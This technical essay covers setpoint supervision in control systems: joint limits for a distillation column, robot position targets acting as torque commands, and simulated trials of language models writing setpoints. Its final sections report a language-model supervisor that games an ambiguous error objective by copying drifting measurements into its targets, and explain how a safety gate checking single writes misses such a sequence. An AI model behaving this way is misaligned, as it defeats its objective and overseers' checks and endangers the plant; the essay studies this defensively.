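The most direct joint limit restricts combinations of setpoints. Suppose reflux and boilup may each settle at most 20 percent of the feed rate away from their present values. Separate limits would have to keep both setpoints within ±0.28 points, since 71.4 × 0.28 is 20. A joint limit can instead use the column's equations directly:

−20 ≤ 39.9·r1 − 31.5·r2 ≤ 20
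−20 ≤ 39.4·r1 − 32.0·r2 ≤ 20,

where r1 and r2 are the changes in the top and bottom setpoints. Both may then rise by a full point together, the top alone by 0.5, and the two in opposite directions by 0.28. These conditions cover only the settled flows. The flows may go further on the way, so a reference governor would also have to check the path.

A rougher check can be made without gains. In the language-model trial on the simulated column, one rule requires only that the top setpoint be higher than the bottom one. A separate gate simulates each proposed pair of setpoints 30 minutes ahead.

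Requiring setpoints to move in fixed proportions is a stricter limit. If the supervisor could move the column's setpoints only in the ratio 0.8 to 1, it could shift both compositions with very small changes in the flows, but it could never set higher purity targets for the products at both ends. Participation factors in the power grid impose this kind of limit.

Engineers can also adjust the supervisor's plant model. *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (2022) uses a relative gain of 12 as the threshold for flagging troublesome pairs in the model of a debutanizer, a column that removes butane and lighter components. It then rounds the gains to a coarser set of values, which makes ten pairs exactly proportional, where none were before. For such a pair, no combination of inputs in the model moves the two outputs independently, so a controller that relies on the model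 has no reason to make extreme moves to separate them. This restrains a supervisor only if it plans with the rounded model.

Another option is to cap the number of setpoints that may change at once. If only one may change per write, the supervisor can still reach +1 and −1, but it needs two writes, and engineers or alarms can check the plant in between. The cap can also make a harmless change require larger flow movements. To raise both setpoints by one point, the supervisor must first raise the top one alone, which drives both flows towards +40 if the column settles before the second write. Raising both at once needs only about 8 units. The supervisor can avoid most of the extra movement by alternating between the loops in small steps.

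Finally, engineers can divide the loops among supervisors that do not share information. Each supervisor then reads only its own loops' measurements and writes only their setpoints, which sets g12 and g21 to zero and makes the composite controller decentralised again. The loops still interact physically through the plant, and dangerous combinations remain possible because one supervisor may choose +1 and the other −1 for unrelated reasons. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* describes a design by Nogueira and Skogestad that assigns one language-model agent to each loop of a ventilation system. In that design, a fixed priority rule outside the agents settles every conflict over constraints.

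### The cost of forbidding coordination

In a strongly interacting plant, a coordinated supervisor can be safer than separate ones. With the 20-percent limit on the column's flows, separate supervisors without access to each other's setpoints have to keep their setpoint changes within ±0.28 points, while a coordinated supervisor can move both setpoints by a full point.

Loops that are safe individually may also be unsafe together. Skogestad and Postlethwaite analyse a plant in which one actuator moves the other loop's measurement five times as strongly as its own. Each loop is stable by itself, but with both switched on, the plant becomes unstable if the reverse interaction has the same sign and is more than a fifth as strong as the second loop's own gain. Approving the loops one by one would not reveal this. Grosdidier (1986) notes that separate controllers have fewer tuning parameters and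 tolerate failures better, but warns that the interactions they ignore can degrade performance or cause instability.

The performance lost by banning coordination depends on the plant. Skogestad and Postlethwaite write that central controllers "can always outperform" decentralised ones, though someone has to build and maintain a sufficiently detailed plant model. They add that the loss from decentralisation is often small, and cite a 1983 proof by Zames and Bensoussan that separate controllers can in theory hold every measurement perfectly, unless the plant has a property that limits how strong the feedback may be, such as an initial response in the wrong direction. Real loops have limited speed, however, and strongly interacting plants do lose performance under decentralised control.

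Other work measures how much performance is lost when controllers are designed separately. Ishizaki and colleagues cite studies of the competitive ratio, which compares the worst-case control cost when each designer knows only one part of the plant with the lowest cost achievable when a designer knows all of it. The first of these studies assumed very simple parts, each with one state variable and its own actuator. The ratio concerns what designers know about the plant, so it does not directly measure the effect of a rule that stops supervisors from sharing live measurements.

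Skogestad and Morari simulate both approaches on the distillation column, using two separate controllers and a central one that calculates reflux and boilup together by inverting the gain matrix. The separate controllers respond acceptably to a setpoint change that resembles a disturbance in the feed rate, but are "extremely sluggish" when only the top setpoint changes. The central controller is fast in both cases if the flows change exactly as commanded, but it responds poorly when those changes have errors of 20 percent.

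The reason is that, with these gains, the central controller raises the top composition by 0.01 points by requesting about 0.4 units more of both reflux and boilup and relying on their effects almost cancelling. If the reflux changes by 20 percent more than requested and the boilup by 20 percent less, the linear model predicts rises of about 0.15 points at the top and 0.17 at the bottom, until feedback corrects them. Such errors are plausible because they are percentages of the change in a flow, not of the whole flow. If a controller requests an increase from 100 to 110 and gets 111, an error of about 1 percent in the flow is a 10 percent error in the change. Skogestad and Morari doubt that a plant can get the error in the change below 5 to 10 percent.

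So coordination is not automatically safer, and a supervisor that reproduces this central controller through fast setpoint writes is just as sensitive. Changing the actuators can help more than banning coordination. When Skogestad and Morari control the top product with the distillate flow instead of the reflux, the relative gain falls from 35 to 0.45, and the central controller works very well even with the same 20-percent errors. But this change requires rebuilding a lower loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) keeps reflux and boilup as the actuators and reports that a single learned controller tracked both compositions in a simulation with essentially the same gains.

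A slower supervisor avoids the sensitivity if it lets the separate composition loops correct the flow errors before it writes again. In this column, the time they need depends on how the two setpoints change relative to each other. If both loops use equally strong integral control and the plant responds at once, they correct errors in opposite directions 140 times more slowly than errors in the ratio 0.8 to 1. If the faster correction has a time constant of one minute, the slower one has a time constant of 2 hours and 20 minutes. A supervisor that writes every five minutes then gives the loops time to settle when it moves the setpoints together, but interrupts them when it moves the setpoints apart.

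## Robots whose position targets act as force commands

In most robots that learn to walk, a neural network reads the sensors and calculates a setpoint for each joint, in the form of a target angle. A lower loop, called a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, turns each target into a torque, the twisting force that the motor applies. *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (Kim, Berseth and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rates as 30 to 100 targets a second from the network and 500 to 2,000 cycles a second for the controller. Although the network never commands a motor directly, researchers who build these robots describe the target angles as a way of commanding torque.

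The controller's formula is

τ = Kp·(a − q) − Kd·v,

where τ is the torque, a the target angle, q the measured angle and v the joint's speed. Kp is the stiffness and Kd the damping. The joint behaves as if a spring pulled it towards the target while a damper resisted its motion. There is no integral term, so a constant error produces a constant torque.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, report that most work on learned four-legged walking uses this scheme. They distinguish it from conventional position control, in which a controller with large gains follows a planned trajectory. The walking robots have no planned trajectory, their target joint speed is always zero, and "the target position is never achieved during the motion". They conclude that networks that output position targets and networks that output torques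 both perform torque control on the real robot.

In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues describe the position targets of a small four-legged robot as "intermediate control variables" and compare them to elastic strings that pull on the joints. They recorded a hind leg while an operator steered the robot around a room, and its joints did not reach their targets.

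### One joint with numbers

Solo12's network writes targets 100 times a second, with a stiffness of 3 N·m/rad and a damping of 0.2 N·m·s/rad. Suppose one of its joints is at 0.8 radians and carries a steady load of 1.2 N·m, and the network writes a target of 1.2 radians. The error of 0.4 radians produces a torque of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 N·m, which balances the load, so the joint stays 23 degrees from its target for as long as the load and the target remain the same.

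If the joint is moving, the target must also make up for the damping. Solving the formula for the target gives

a = q + (τ + Kd·v)/Kp.

The same inversion turned the heated vessel's temperature setpoint into a heater command, but it is simpler here because there is no integral term to track. When the joint is at 0.8 radians and moving at 2 radians per second, a torque of 1.2 newton-metres requires a target of 0.8 + (1.2 + 0.4)/3 = 1.33 radians. By the next write, 10 milliseconds later, the joint has moved 0.02 radians closer to the target. If its speed has not changed, the torque has fallen by 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 newton-metres, or 5 percent. So between writes, the position target acts almost like a torque command.

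The position targets act as force commands because the joint responds slowly compared with how often the network rewrites them. Assuming the joint turns a part with a moment of inertia of 0.0033 kilogram square metres, its closed-loop time constant is 72 milliseconds, long enough for the network to write seven more targets.

In *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion*, Sajja, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) used the inversion to train a network to imitate a model predictive controller that outputs joint torques. They recorded 600,000 samples in simulation for each of three gaits (trotting, jumping and bounding), converted every recorded torque into a target angle with the formula above, and trained the network to predict these targets from the robot's sensors. The conversion itself is exact, since putting the target back into the PD formula returns the recorded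 torque.

On recordings from a real Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, the network's predictions differed from the converted targets by an average of 0.008 radians for trotting and 0.010 for walking. The effect on torque depends on the stiffness, and at a stiffness of 20, an error of 0.01 radians changes the torque by 0.2 newton-metres. These errors do not measure how well the robot walks, although Sajja and colleagues report running the network on the Go1. The PD formula is the same for every gait, and the targets alone determine whether the robot trots, jumps or bounds.

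### The gap as a measurement

The distance between a joint and its target also depends on whether the foot is on the ground. When a foot lands, the leg meets resistance and the joint falls further behind its target. Aractingi and colleagues explain that this distance, the position error, is related to torque and carries information about foot contact, so they feed its last three values back to the network, together with the network's last two outputs.

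This feedback may help the network work without exact values for the lower loop's stiffness and damping. During training, Aractingi and colleagues varied the stiffness at random between about 2 and 6 and the damping between about 0.1 and 0.3. At a stiffness of 6, a given error produces three times as much torque as at 2. A supervisor that calculated each target from the inversion formula, assuming a stiffness of 3, would get the torque badly wrong at either end of that range. The trained network still kept the robot walking, and it worked on the real Solo12 at the first attempt. It reads the joints every 10 milliseconds, so it can correct the motion without calculating the torque accurately.

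### Targets and torques compared

Several groups have trained both networks that output torques directly and networks that output position targets, and the results differ in ways that do not follow from the inversion formula. If position targets can stand in for torques, the torque networks should do no better than the others. The training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

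The preference for position targets goes back to work on simulated characters. In 2017, Peng and van de Panne compared several kinds of output for characters that imitate recorded motions, and found that the characters learned faster and earned higher final rewards with targets than with torques. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, object that the comparison for a four-legged character ran targets and torques at the same frequency. They argue that torques need a higher frequency, and point out that the torque results in the 2017 study improved as the frequency rose.

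Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, got a different result when characters had to learn to move without a motion to imitate. Both kinds of network ran at 60 outputs a second, with the PD controller at 300. The networks that output targets often learned faster at first but sometimes settled at a lower reward. One reason is that a fixed set of target angles, unlike a fixed set of torques, is enough to keep a character standing. Standing earns the reward for not falling over, so training can get stuck there. Reda and colleagues add that the test tasks had been designed for torques, which may have put the targets at a disadvantage. In the imitation tasks, the recorded motion had also supplied good default targets.

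Chen and colleagues made the comparison on hardware with a Unitree A1, another commercial four-legged robot.

| | Position targets | Torques |
|---|---|---|
| Network outputs per second | 50 | 200 |
| Lower loop | PD at 200 cycles per second, stiffness 20, damping 0.5 | none |
| Downward kicks while standing | fell after the second | recovered from all three |

The torque network recovered from the third kick, the hardest, even though it pushed the robot's body to the floor. Neither network was trained with downward kicks. But the plot shows a single sequence of kicks for each network, and the two designs differ in more than the type of output. The torque network recalculated its output four times as often. Chen and colleagues also had to change the reward for the position-target network, because it did not learn to walk with the original one. They consider resistance to kicks a likely benefit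 of torque control and note that training with downward kicks could improve the position-target network.

A separate simulation with a simpler reward compared a torque network with position-target networks trained at stiffnesses of 40, 60 and 80. The torque network learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher reward than all three.

Kim and colleagues matched the rates more closely, with both networks producing 250 outputs a second for TOCABI, a two-legged robot 1.8 metres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. In the target version, a PD controller ran at 2,000 cycles a second. They report that the torque network needed less tuning for different robots and tasks, and that the target network was more vulnerable to differences between simulation and reality. They also had the robot walk with the torque network running at rates from 250 down to 62 outputs a second. Those rates are within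 the usual range for target networks and far below the 1,000 a second that Ha and colleagues give as an example for torque networks.

Torque networks start slowly because an untrained network outputs values near zero. If the outputs are changes to the target angles of a standing pose, the PD controller holds the robot up from the beginning. If they are torques, the robot collapses and must first learn to carry its own weight. Kim and colleagues shortened this stage by training the torque network, before the main training, on 200,000 examples of the torques needed to hold the robot up against gravity.

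Researchers disagree about whether networks that output position targets or networks that output torques move more easily from simulation to a real robot. Aractingi and colleagues expect torques to be harder, because a PD controller with suitable gains keeps a joint stable, while direct torques can make a leg's motion diverge, especially when the foot is in the air. Chen and colleagues had the same worry but found no extra difficulty on the A1, and Kim and colleagues found an advantage for torques on TOCABI. These two results should carry more weight because Aractingi and colleagues did not test a torque network, but two robots are too few to settle the question.

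These comparisons do not refute the inversion. The formula shows that a target can produce any torque within the motor's limits at the moment of writing. It does not show that training will find the same behaviour, and it does not cover the time between writes. Suppose the network writes 50 targets a second and a kick moves a joint by 0.05 radians just after a write. At a stiffness of 20, the PD controller adds 1 newton-metre of torque against the movement before the network can respond. The lower loop therefore still affects how the robot responds to a blow, even though the network determines how it walks.

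### What happens as the stiffness rises

The table repeats the one-joint calculation for three stiffness values, with damping kept at 0.2. The third and fourth columns are calculated for a joint that moves at a constant 2 radians per second and needs a torque of 1.2 newton-metres.

| Stiffness | Gap under a steady load of 1.2 N·m | How far ahead the target must be | Torque 10 ms later | Torque error if the target is 0.01 rad off |
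|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 rad (23°) | 0.53 rad | 1.14 N·m | 0.03 N·m |
| 12 | 0.10 rad (6°) | 0.13 rad | 0.96 N·m | 0.12 N·m |
| 60 | 0.02 rad (1°) | 0.03 rad | 0 | 0.60 N·m |

At a stiffness of 60, the joint settles within about a degree of its target, so the target acts as an ordinary position command. It no longer works as a torque command at 100 writes a second, because the joint's movement reduces the torque from 1.2 newton-metres to zero before the next write. With the damping raised to prevent oscillation, the joint's time constant would be 16 milliseconds instead of 72.

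The network could regain influence over the torque by writing targets more often. Between writes, the torque of a joint at constant speed drops by Kp × speed × write period. At 1,000 writes a second and a stiffness of 60, the drop is 0.12 newton-metres, or 10 percent. The targets would also have to be more accurate, as the last column shows. Raising the stiffness therefore makes the torque much harder for the network to control at a given write frequency, though still possible in principle.

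Limiting how far a target can be from the joint's current position also protects less against large forces when the joint is stiff. If the limit is 0.1 radians, the position error can produce at most 0.3 newton-metres of torque at a stiffness of 3 newton-metres per radian, but 6 newton-metres at a stiffness of 60. Small changes in the target can therefore jolt a joint violently even if it follows its targets closely.

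Designers often avoid this because of ground contact. If a foot lands slightly earlier than expected, the joint stops short of its target. Kim and colleagues warn that the PD controller then keeps pushing towards the target however much torque that takes, and the impact can throw the robot off balance.

A 2021 study by Xie and others on Laikago, a four-legged robot, supports using low stiffness. Ha and colleagues count low stiffness among the main reasons the robot could walk with a network trained in simulation without the usual randomisation. According to Chen and colleagues, the study found that high stiffness can make the real robot unstable, while low stiffness makes the network behave like a torque controller and leaves larger tracking errors.

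In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025) tested fixed stiffnesses of 20 and 50 and several networks that choose both the targets and a stiffness between 20 and 60. They trained the networks with pushes of 50 to 150 newtons, then applied pushes of up to 300 newtons to the simulated robot while it walked. The table gives the share of pushes it survived.

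| Network | Pushes below 150 N | Pushes below 200 N | Pushes below 300 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stiffness of 20 | 99.1% | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Fixed stiffness of 50 | 99.8% | 97.2% | 81.8% |
| One chosen stiffness per leg | 99.7% | 97.7% | 85.7% |
| One chosen stiffness per joint | 98.7% | 96.1% | 90.4% |

Neither fixed stiffness was clearly better at withstanding pushes. The stiffer setting followed the commanded walking speed more closely, while the softer one used less energy. Stiffnesses above 50 made training unstable. The network with one stiffness per leg followed the commanded speed best of all, and the network with one stiffness per joint followed it worst, although it survived the most pushes overall.

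Training can also discourage the use of targets as forces. Spoljaric and colleagues gave their networks a small penalty for the distance between each target and the joint's angle at the next step. They did not test what happens without the penalty. Such a penalty affects only what the network learns, so nothing enforces it while the robot is running.

A network that sets the stiffness changes the tuning of the lower loop, so it does more than write setpoints. This makes little difference at the moment of a write, since a suitable target would give the same torque at any stiffness. The stiffness matters afterwards, when the lower loop responds to a push on its own. In one of Spoljaric and colleagues' simulations, the robot was pushed from the front left with 190 newtons. It fell with either of two fixed stiffnesses but recovered when the network could stiffen the legs on the far side and relax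 those nearest the push.

In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026) describe a bicycle robot with both soft and stiff joints. They trained separate networks for its stunts, which include front flips and jumps onto tables one metre high. The networks output 50 setpoints a second for each driven joint, and a PD controller on the robot runs at 8,000 cycles a second. The rear wheel's setpoint is a speed instead of an angle, because a rolling wheel's angle grows without limit.

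The engineers chose different settings for different stunts. They gave the highest stiffness to networks that have to reproduce a reference motion closely. For the stunt in which the robot throws itself from its back onto its wheels, they made the same network output move the setpoints of two joints further than in other stunts. Fahmi and colleagues believe this helps the network discover the explosive movement it needs. With these settings, the engineers decide how far a setpoint acts as a position and how much force it can produce.

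### From robots to process plants

Walking robots show that a system that can only write setpoints can still determine what the actuators do, many times a second. Their designers built them to work this way, so it doesn't follow that the same happens wherever an AI writes setpoints.

Position targets can act as force commands partly because of the hardware. Ha and colleagues explain that electric robots traditionally needed gearboxes with high ratios, whose friction made it impossible to control a joint's torque through the motor current alone. Many newer legged robots have powerful motors with low gear ratios, so outside forces can turn the joints and the current largely determines the torque. Designers then set a low stiffness, rewrite the targets frequently and allow them a wide range. On the A1, for example, the safe torque limit is 33 newton-metres. At a stiffness of 20, a stationary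 joint reaches that limit only if the target is 1.65 radians, or 95 degrees, away. Chen and colleagues limit the torque itself, so the limit applies whatever their torque network outputs.

In process plants, by contrast, engineers usually tune a temperature loop so that the temperature reaches its setpoint, and they limit the setpoint to acceptable temperatures. Most loops have integral action, so a lasting gap between setpoint and measurement does not produce a steady actuator command. A robot's network can maintain a steady torque by leaving a target 0.4 radians away from a loaded joint, while the vessel's supervisor has to keep moving its setpoint to hold the heater at a chosen power.

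The write periods also differ relative to the speed of the loop. Solo12's network writes about seven times within the joint's calculated time constant. A supervisor would need to write every 2.8 seconds to match that rate relative to the vessel's 20-second time constant.

Training also affects whether a controller uses position targets as force commands. Aractingi and colleagues trained their network for about 300 million simulated steps, with the PD controller included in the simulation, and rewarded it for following a commanded walking speed. The network therefore had ample opportunity to learn how its targets affected the motors. A supervisor that was never trained on a plant, or that is rewarded only for where the plant settles, is much less likely to use setpoints this way, though someone could still program it with the inversion formula.

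Some loops in a plant can resemble a robot's joint more closely than the example loop does. Suppose the vessel had a purely proportional controller with a gain of 1. To get 20 extra points of heater power, the supervisor would write a setpoint 20 degrees above the present temperature. The heater would still supply 19 of those points after five seconds and 13 after a minute. In the original loop, a setpoint 4 degrees higher gives the same 20 points at first, but only 16.5 remain after five seconds and fewer than 5 after a minute. An engineer looking for loops where setpoints could act as actuator commands can therefore start with those that have a low gain and no integral term, even if they follow their setpoints poorly.

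## Language models writing setpoints to simulated plants

A general-purpose language model, unlike a walking robot's network, has not been trained on the plant it supervises. It receives a description of the plant's state and returns new setpoints as text, typically minutes apart. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, a preprint of July 2026, Christian Rosenthal tested this on a simulated distillation column with two strongly interacting composition loops. He ran the same disturbances with and without the language model, and with and without a check on its output.

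### Four ways to run one column

The specification is 99 percent light component in the top product and 1 percent in the bottom product. All four configurations use the same level controllers.

| Configuration | Who chooses the composition setpoints | What adjusts reflux and boilup |
|---|---|---|
| PID only | nobody; they stay at the specification | two PID controllers |
| Predictive control | nobody; they stay at the specification | one linear predictive controller |
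| Language model | the model, every five minutes | the same predictive controller |
| Language model with gate | the model, subject to a simulation of each proposal | the same predictive controller |

In the main comparison, the layer below the language model is a predictive controller that calculates both flows together from a linear model of the column. It solves its optimisation every five minutes, as often as the language model writes targets. The supervisor is slow in absolute terms, but a new pair of targets can arrive every time the lower controller acts, so the two layers have no timescale separation.

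In each cycle, a program puts the measured compositions, the flows, the feed conditions and the running error into a prompt. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, returns two targets and a written reason. Fixed rules reject targets that are physically impossible or that put the top composition below the bottom one, and the model gets up to two more attempts. If those fail too, the last accepted pair stays in use. A rate limiter slows each accepted change before it reaches the predictive controller. A run lasts an hour and contains twelve writes.

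### Reaching the specification and holding it

Rosenthal measures performance by the integral of absolute error, which adds up the distance from the specification over time. A composition that is one percentage point off for an hour contributes 0.6. He compares configurations by the 95th percentile of this error, so the comparison mostly reflects the bad runs. The main trial covers 16 operating points, with feed rates from 80 to 120 percent of normal and a light component making up 45 to 55 percent of the feed.

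In one task, the column starts with an unusual feed but with the reflux and boilup that suit its normal feed, and it has to reach the specification from there. The language model's error was 0.35 times that of the predictive controller alone, or 0.36 times at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. In the other task, the column starts at the specification and the feed changes after five minutes. The language model's error was then about ten times that of the predictive controller alone (3.90 against 0.38), or 16 times at the upper end of the interval.

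The favourable result is the weaker of the two. The predictive controller uses a linear model, and Rosenthal found no single tuning that worked well both at the normal feed and away from it. He chose a compromise that still fails when the feed rate is low, and he did not test a nonlinear predictive controller or one that changes its tuning with the operating point. The errors are also very large, at about 59 for the language model and 162 for the predictive controller. Even if these totals cover all five one-hour scenarios, the two compositions together were about 20 percentage points off on average under the language model. By Rosenthal's count, about 416 of the 800 runs of this kind with DeepSeek's model collapsed.

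This task also differs from a supervisor's usual one because the specification never changed. One scenario was supposed to raise the top setpoint by half a percentage point, but the evaluation program held it at the specification, so the scenario ran for an hour with no disturbance. The trial therefore did not test moving a plant to a new target.

Rosenthal repeated the trial with a second model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. It also rejected disturbances worse than the predictive controller alone, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 2. In the other task, only 33 of its 800 runs finished, too few to confirm DeepSeek's advantage. The two models also had different sampling settings, and only one reasoned before answering, so the gap between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10 may not come from the models themselves.

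### The same PID controllers with and without a language model

In a smaller test that more closely resembles the heated vessel, Rosenthal placed the language model above the original two PID controllers, without retuning them, and ran the column at its normal feed. The table gives the error for each change in the feed, using the median of ten runs for results that involve the language model.

| Change in the feed | PID alone | Language model over PID | Predictive control alone | Language model over predictive control |
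|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more feed | 0.331 | 1.020 | 0.013 | 0.133 |
| 20% less feed | 0.304 | 0.549 | 0.021 | 0.198 |
| 10% more light component | 0.018 | 0.139 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 10% less light component | 0.018 | 0.147 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

The PID controllers allowed about two to eight times as much error when the language model wrote their setpoints as when they ran on their own, although their formula and tuning had not changed. Twelve setpoint writes an hour were enough to make the column respond much worse to the same disturbances.

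Small differences in this table mean little. When the light component in the feed rose by 10 percent, the language model over predictive control performed as if it had written the specification at every cycle, which should give the same error as predictive control alone. The table instead lists errors of 0.004 and 0.012, presumably because the figures without the language model come from a separate set of runs. Most of the gaps in the two PID columns are much larger than this difference.

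### How the target followed the column

The worst disturbance runs started with a feed rate of 120 percent of normal and 55 percent light component, and the feed then rose by a further 20 percent. The language model abandoned the specification in 6 of 10 runs.

1. The column starts at the specification, with a target of 1 percent light component at the bottom.
2. The feed rises, and with it the share of light component in the bottom product.
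3. At its next write, the model reads the higher composition in the prompt and adopts it as the new target.
4. The predictive controller compares the column with the new target and finds little to correct. As in the vessel whose setpoint copies its temperature, nothing now pulls the column back.
5. The composition drifts further, and the next target follows it.

In one such run, the bottom product was heading toward 69 percent light component. The largest error among the ten runs was 11.5, and the runs that held the specification had far smaller errors. At a second operating point, with the same high feed rate but less light component in the feed, the model did the same with the top product in 5 of 10 runs, lowering the target as the purity fell until the column collapsed. It described doing this in its written reasons.

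The prompt had instructed the model to minimise the integral of absolute error but did not define the value from which to measure error. Rosenthal measures it from the specification. If it is measured from the current target, the error is small whenever the target copies the plant's output, so making the target follow the column was one way to carry out the instruction.

These writes came five minutes apart. The targets were physically possible, the top target stayed above the bottom one, and the rate limiter slowed every change. None of these rules refers to the specification, so they don't prevent a long series of small moves away from it. An engineer who knew only the predictive controller's equations would have expected it to bring the column back. To predict the flows in these six runs, the engineer would also have needed to know that the supervisor was copying the measurements into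 the targets. By that test, the supervisor had changed the rule for how the column responds to disturbances, although nobody had designed it to.

Rosenthal never varied the write period or the rate limit, so it is unknown how much the five-minute interval contributed. If the column behaves like the heated vessel, fewer writes would have made each shift in the target smaller without removing it. Repeating the ten runs with writes every minute, every fifteen minutes and once an hour would measure the interval's effect.

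### What a 30-minute simulation caught

The fourth configuration adds a gate between the language model and the rate limiter. At every write, the gate copies the state of the simulated column, applies the proposed targets and runs the copy 30 minutes ahead, with the lower layer working normally and the feed held constant. It then checks the result against nine fixed limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the copy breaks a limit, the gate blocks the proposal, keeps the last targets it accepted, and records which limit was broken and by how much.

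At the operating point where six runs had drifted, the gate blocked 23 of 120 proposals in ten new runs. In every case the bottom product would have exceeded its limit of 3 percent light component within the first five minutes of the simulation. At the second operating point the gate blocked 24 of 120, all because of the 97 percent minimum for top purity.

| Operating point | Worst error without the gate | Worst error with the gate | Median without | Median with |
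|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom product drifts | 11.5 | 0.77 | 6.4 | 0.49 |
| Top product drifts | 9.5 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.51 |

Rosenthal found no run in which the gate brought the column's compositions back to within 0.1 percentage points of specification by the end of the hour. When the gate blocks a proposal, it substitutes the last accepted target. By then, that target has already moved most of the way to the limit, so the gate keeps the column there.

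In an earlier round of runs, the gate sometimes blocked recovery. The language model proposed returning to the specification, the simulation predicted a negative flow on the way, and the gate kept the drifted target. This accounted for 7 of the 48 blocks in that round and none of the 47 in the later one, so it seems to depend on the details of a run.

All these figures come from a gate that forecasts with an exact copy of the column, including all 82 of its internal variables, so its forecasts are as good as they can be. A gate on a real plant would have fewer measurements and a less accurate model.

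### One write and a sequence of writes

The gate passed the early steps of the drift because each was acceptable on its own. If the bottom composition is 1.5 percent and the proposed target is also 1.5 percent, a column that keeps this target for 30 minutes stays close to 1.5 percent and well inside every limit. The harm comes from later targets, which the simulation does not include.

The heated vessel gives a numerical example of the same effect. Suppose the temperature must stay within 5 degrees of 60 °C, and a supervisor writes a new setpoint every 300 seconds, each 10 percent further from 60 °C than the vessel's current temperature. The vessel starts one degree too warm. In a simulation of any single write, the temperature moves smoothly to the new setpoint and stays there. The first 16 setpoints therefore pass the check, and after 80 minutes the vessel is at 64.6 °C. The check blocks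 the seventeenth, at 65.05 °C, and the vessel stays at 64.6 °C for as long as the supervisor keeps repeating that proposal.

A reference governor would not do better here, because it also checks each setpoint as if it stayed in place. Its guarantee can cover the whole future and every disturbance up to a stated size, whereas the gate checks only the next 30 minutes and assumes a constant feed. But both let the supervisor move the plant anywhere within the stated limits through a series of individually acceptable setpoints.

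The simulation would have to include the supervisor to judge a sequence of setpoints. For each proposal, the gate would call the language model about five more times, once for each later write in the simulated half hour. The forecast would be right only if the model later wrote the same targets in the actual run. DeepSeek's model ran at a sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is) at which runs with the same random seed gave different results.

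A check that takes much less work compares each target with the specification instead of the plant's limits. A target of 1.5 percent where the specification is 1 percent stands out at the first write, long before the column is in any danger. But a supervisor meant to find better setpoints must be able to depart from the old ones, so someone must decide how far it may go without approval.

### A specification on the edge of its limit

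Across all gated runs, which covered four operating points and five scenarios, the gate examined 1,839 proposals and blocked 590. The drift caused only a few dozen of these blocks. The other 534 occurred because the specification for the top product, 99 percent, was also the upper limit the gate enforced. After most of the feed changes, the lower controller settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above 99 percent, so the simulated copy broke the limit whatever the language model proposed.

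At a feed rate of 80 percent, the gate stopped all 50 runs at the first write because the copy crossed the limit within six seconds of simulated time and there was no earlier accepted target to fall back on. The language model had proposed the specification itself. Without the gate, the plant had behaved well at this feed rate.

At the normal feed, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 writes in every run of three scenarios. Only the first target, the specification, took effect, and after that the language model had no influence on the column. Performance with the gate was as good as without it, or better. When the feed fell by 20 percent, the median error was 0.06 with the gate and 0.20 without it.

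Rosenthal sorts the 590 blocks by their effect. In 318 cases, the gate replaced a target that differed from the specification with the specification. In 221, the proposed target already equalled the specification, so the gate blocked it and then applied the same value. The remaining 51 blocks ended the run. The number of blocked proposals is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a check prevents. Before the runs, Rosenthal recorded a prediction that the gate would stay idle at the normal feed. This prediction was wrong, as were others he recorded. The remedy he ranks first, which he has not tested, is to set the target inside the limit by about as much as the lower controller overshoots.

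One person designed, ran and wrote up this trial, which used a single simulated column. The code and logs are public. The mechanism of the drift is easy to follow and doesn't depend on anything specific to distillation, so it probably generalizes to other plants better than the exact ratios do.

### One more instruction in the prompt

Rosenthal then added one clarifying instruction to the prompt and repeated the ungated runs at three operating points. The number of runs that drifted fell from 6 of 10 to none at the first point and from 5 of 10 to none at the second. At the first point, the median error fell from 6.4 to 0.13, well below the error with the gate. At the third point, where no run had drifted before, the error also fell slightly. He tested the new prompt only on DeepSeek's model, although he had first seen the drift in one of Nvidia's.

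At the point where the bottom product had drifted, all ten runs with the new prompt held the specification at all twelve writes. The supervisor performed best on this task when it wrote the same two setpoints every five minutes, regardless of the measurements. The language model was therefore no longer providing feedback, and the lower controller dealt with the disturbance alone.

Nothing enforces an instruction in a prompt, and another ambiguity might appear only under an untested disturbance. The gate still limits the damage then, but with the gate alone, the plant would have spent the hour close to its purity limit.

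### Agents in place of the lower loops

Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, turn each feedback loop of a plant into a language-model agent. Its prompt contains the measurement it is responsible for, the setpoint and the loop's priority. The agents replace the lower control layer instead of writing setpoints to an unaltered one, so a comparison of the old and new configurations would show that the control law has changed.

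The safety of the design depends on the logic that connects the loops. If the temperature loop in a barn outputs a fan speed of 40 percent and the humidity loop outputs 60 percent, a MAX selector, a standard element of process control, passes on the higher value. Other fixed rules bring in a second actuator when the first reaches its limit. Nogueira and Skogestad test one version in which these rules resolve every conflict, and another in which a second language model, Claude, does so at a slower pace, which makes the outcome depend on a language model again.

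Their test simulates four days of ventilation in a dairy barn, in a mix of seasons. The agents are small models (Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters) that run every five minutes on a single consumer graphics card without an internet connection. They explain each action in writing for the operators' logbook. As in Rosenthal's runs, the written reasons make it easier to find out afterwards why a plant drifted.

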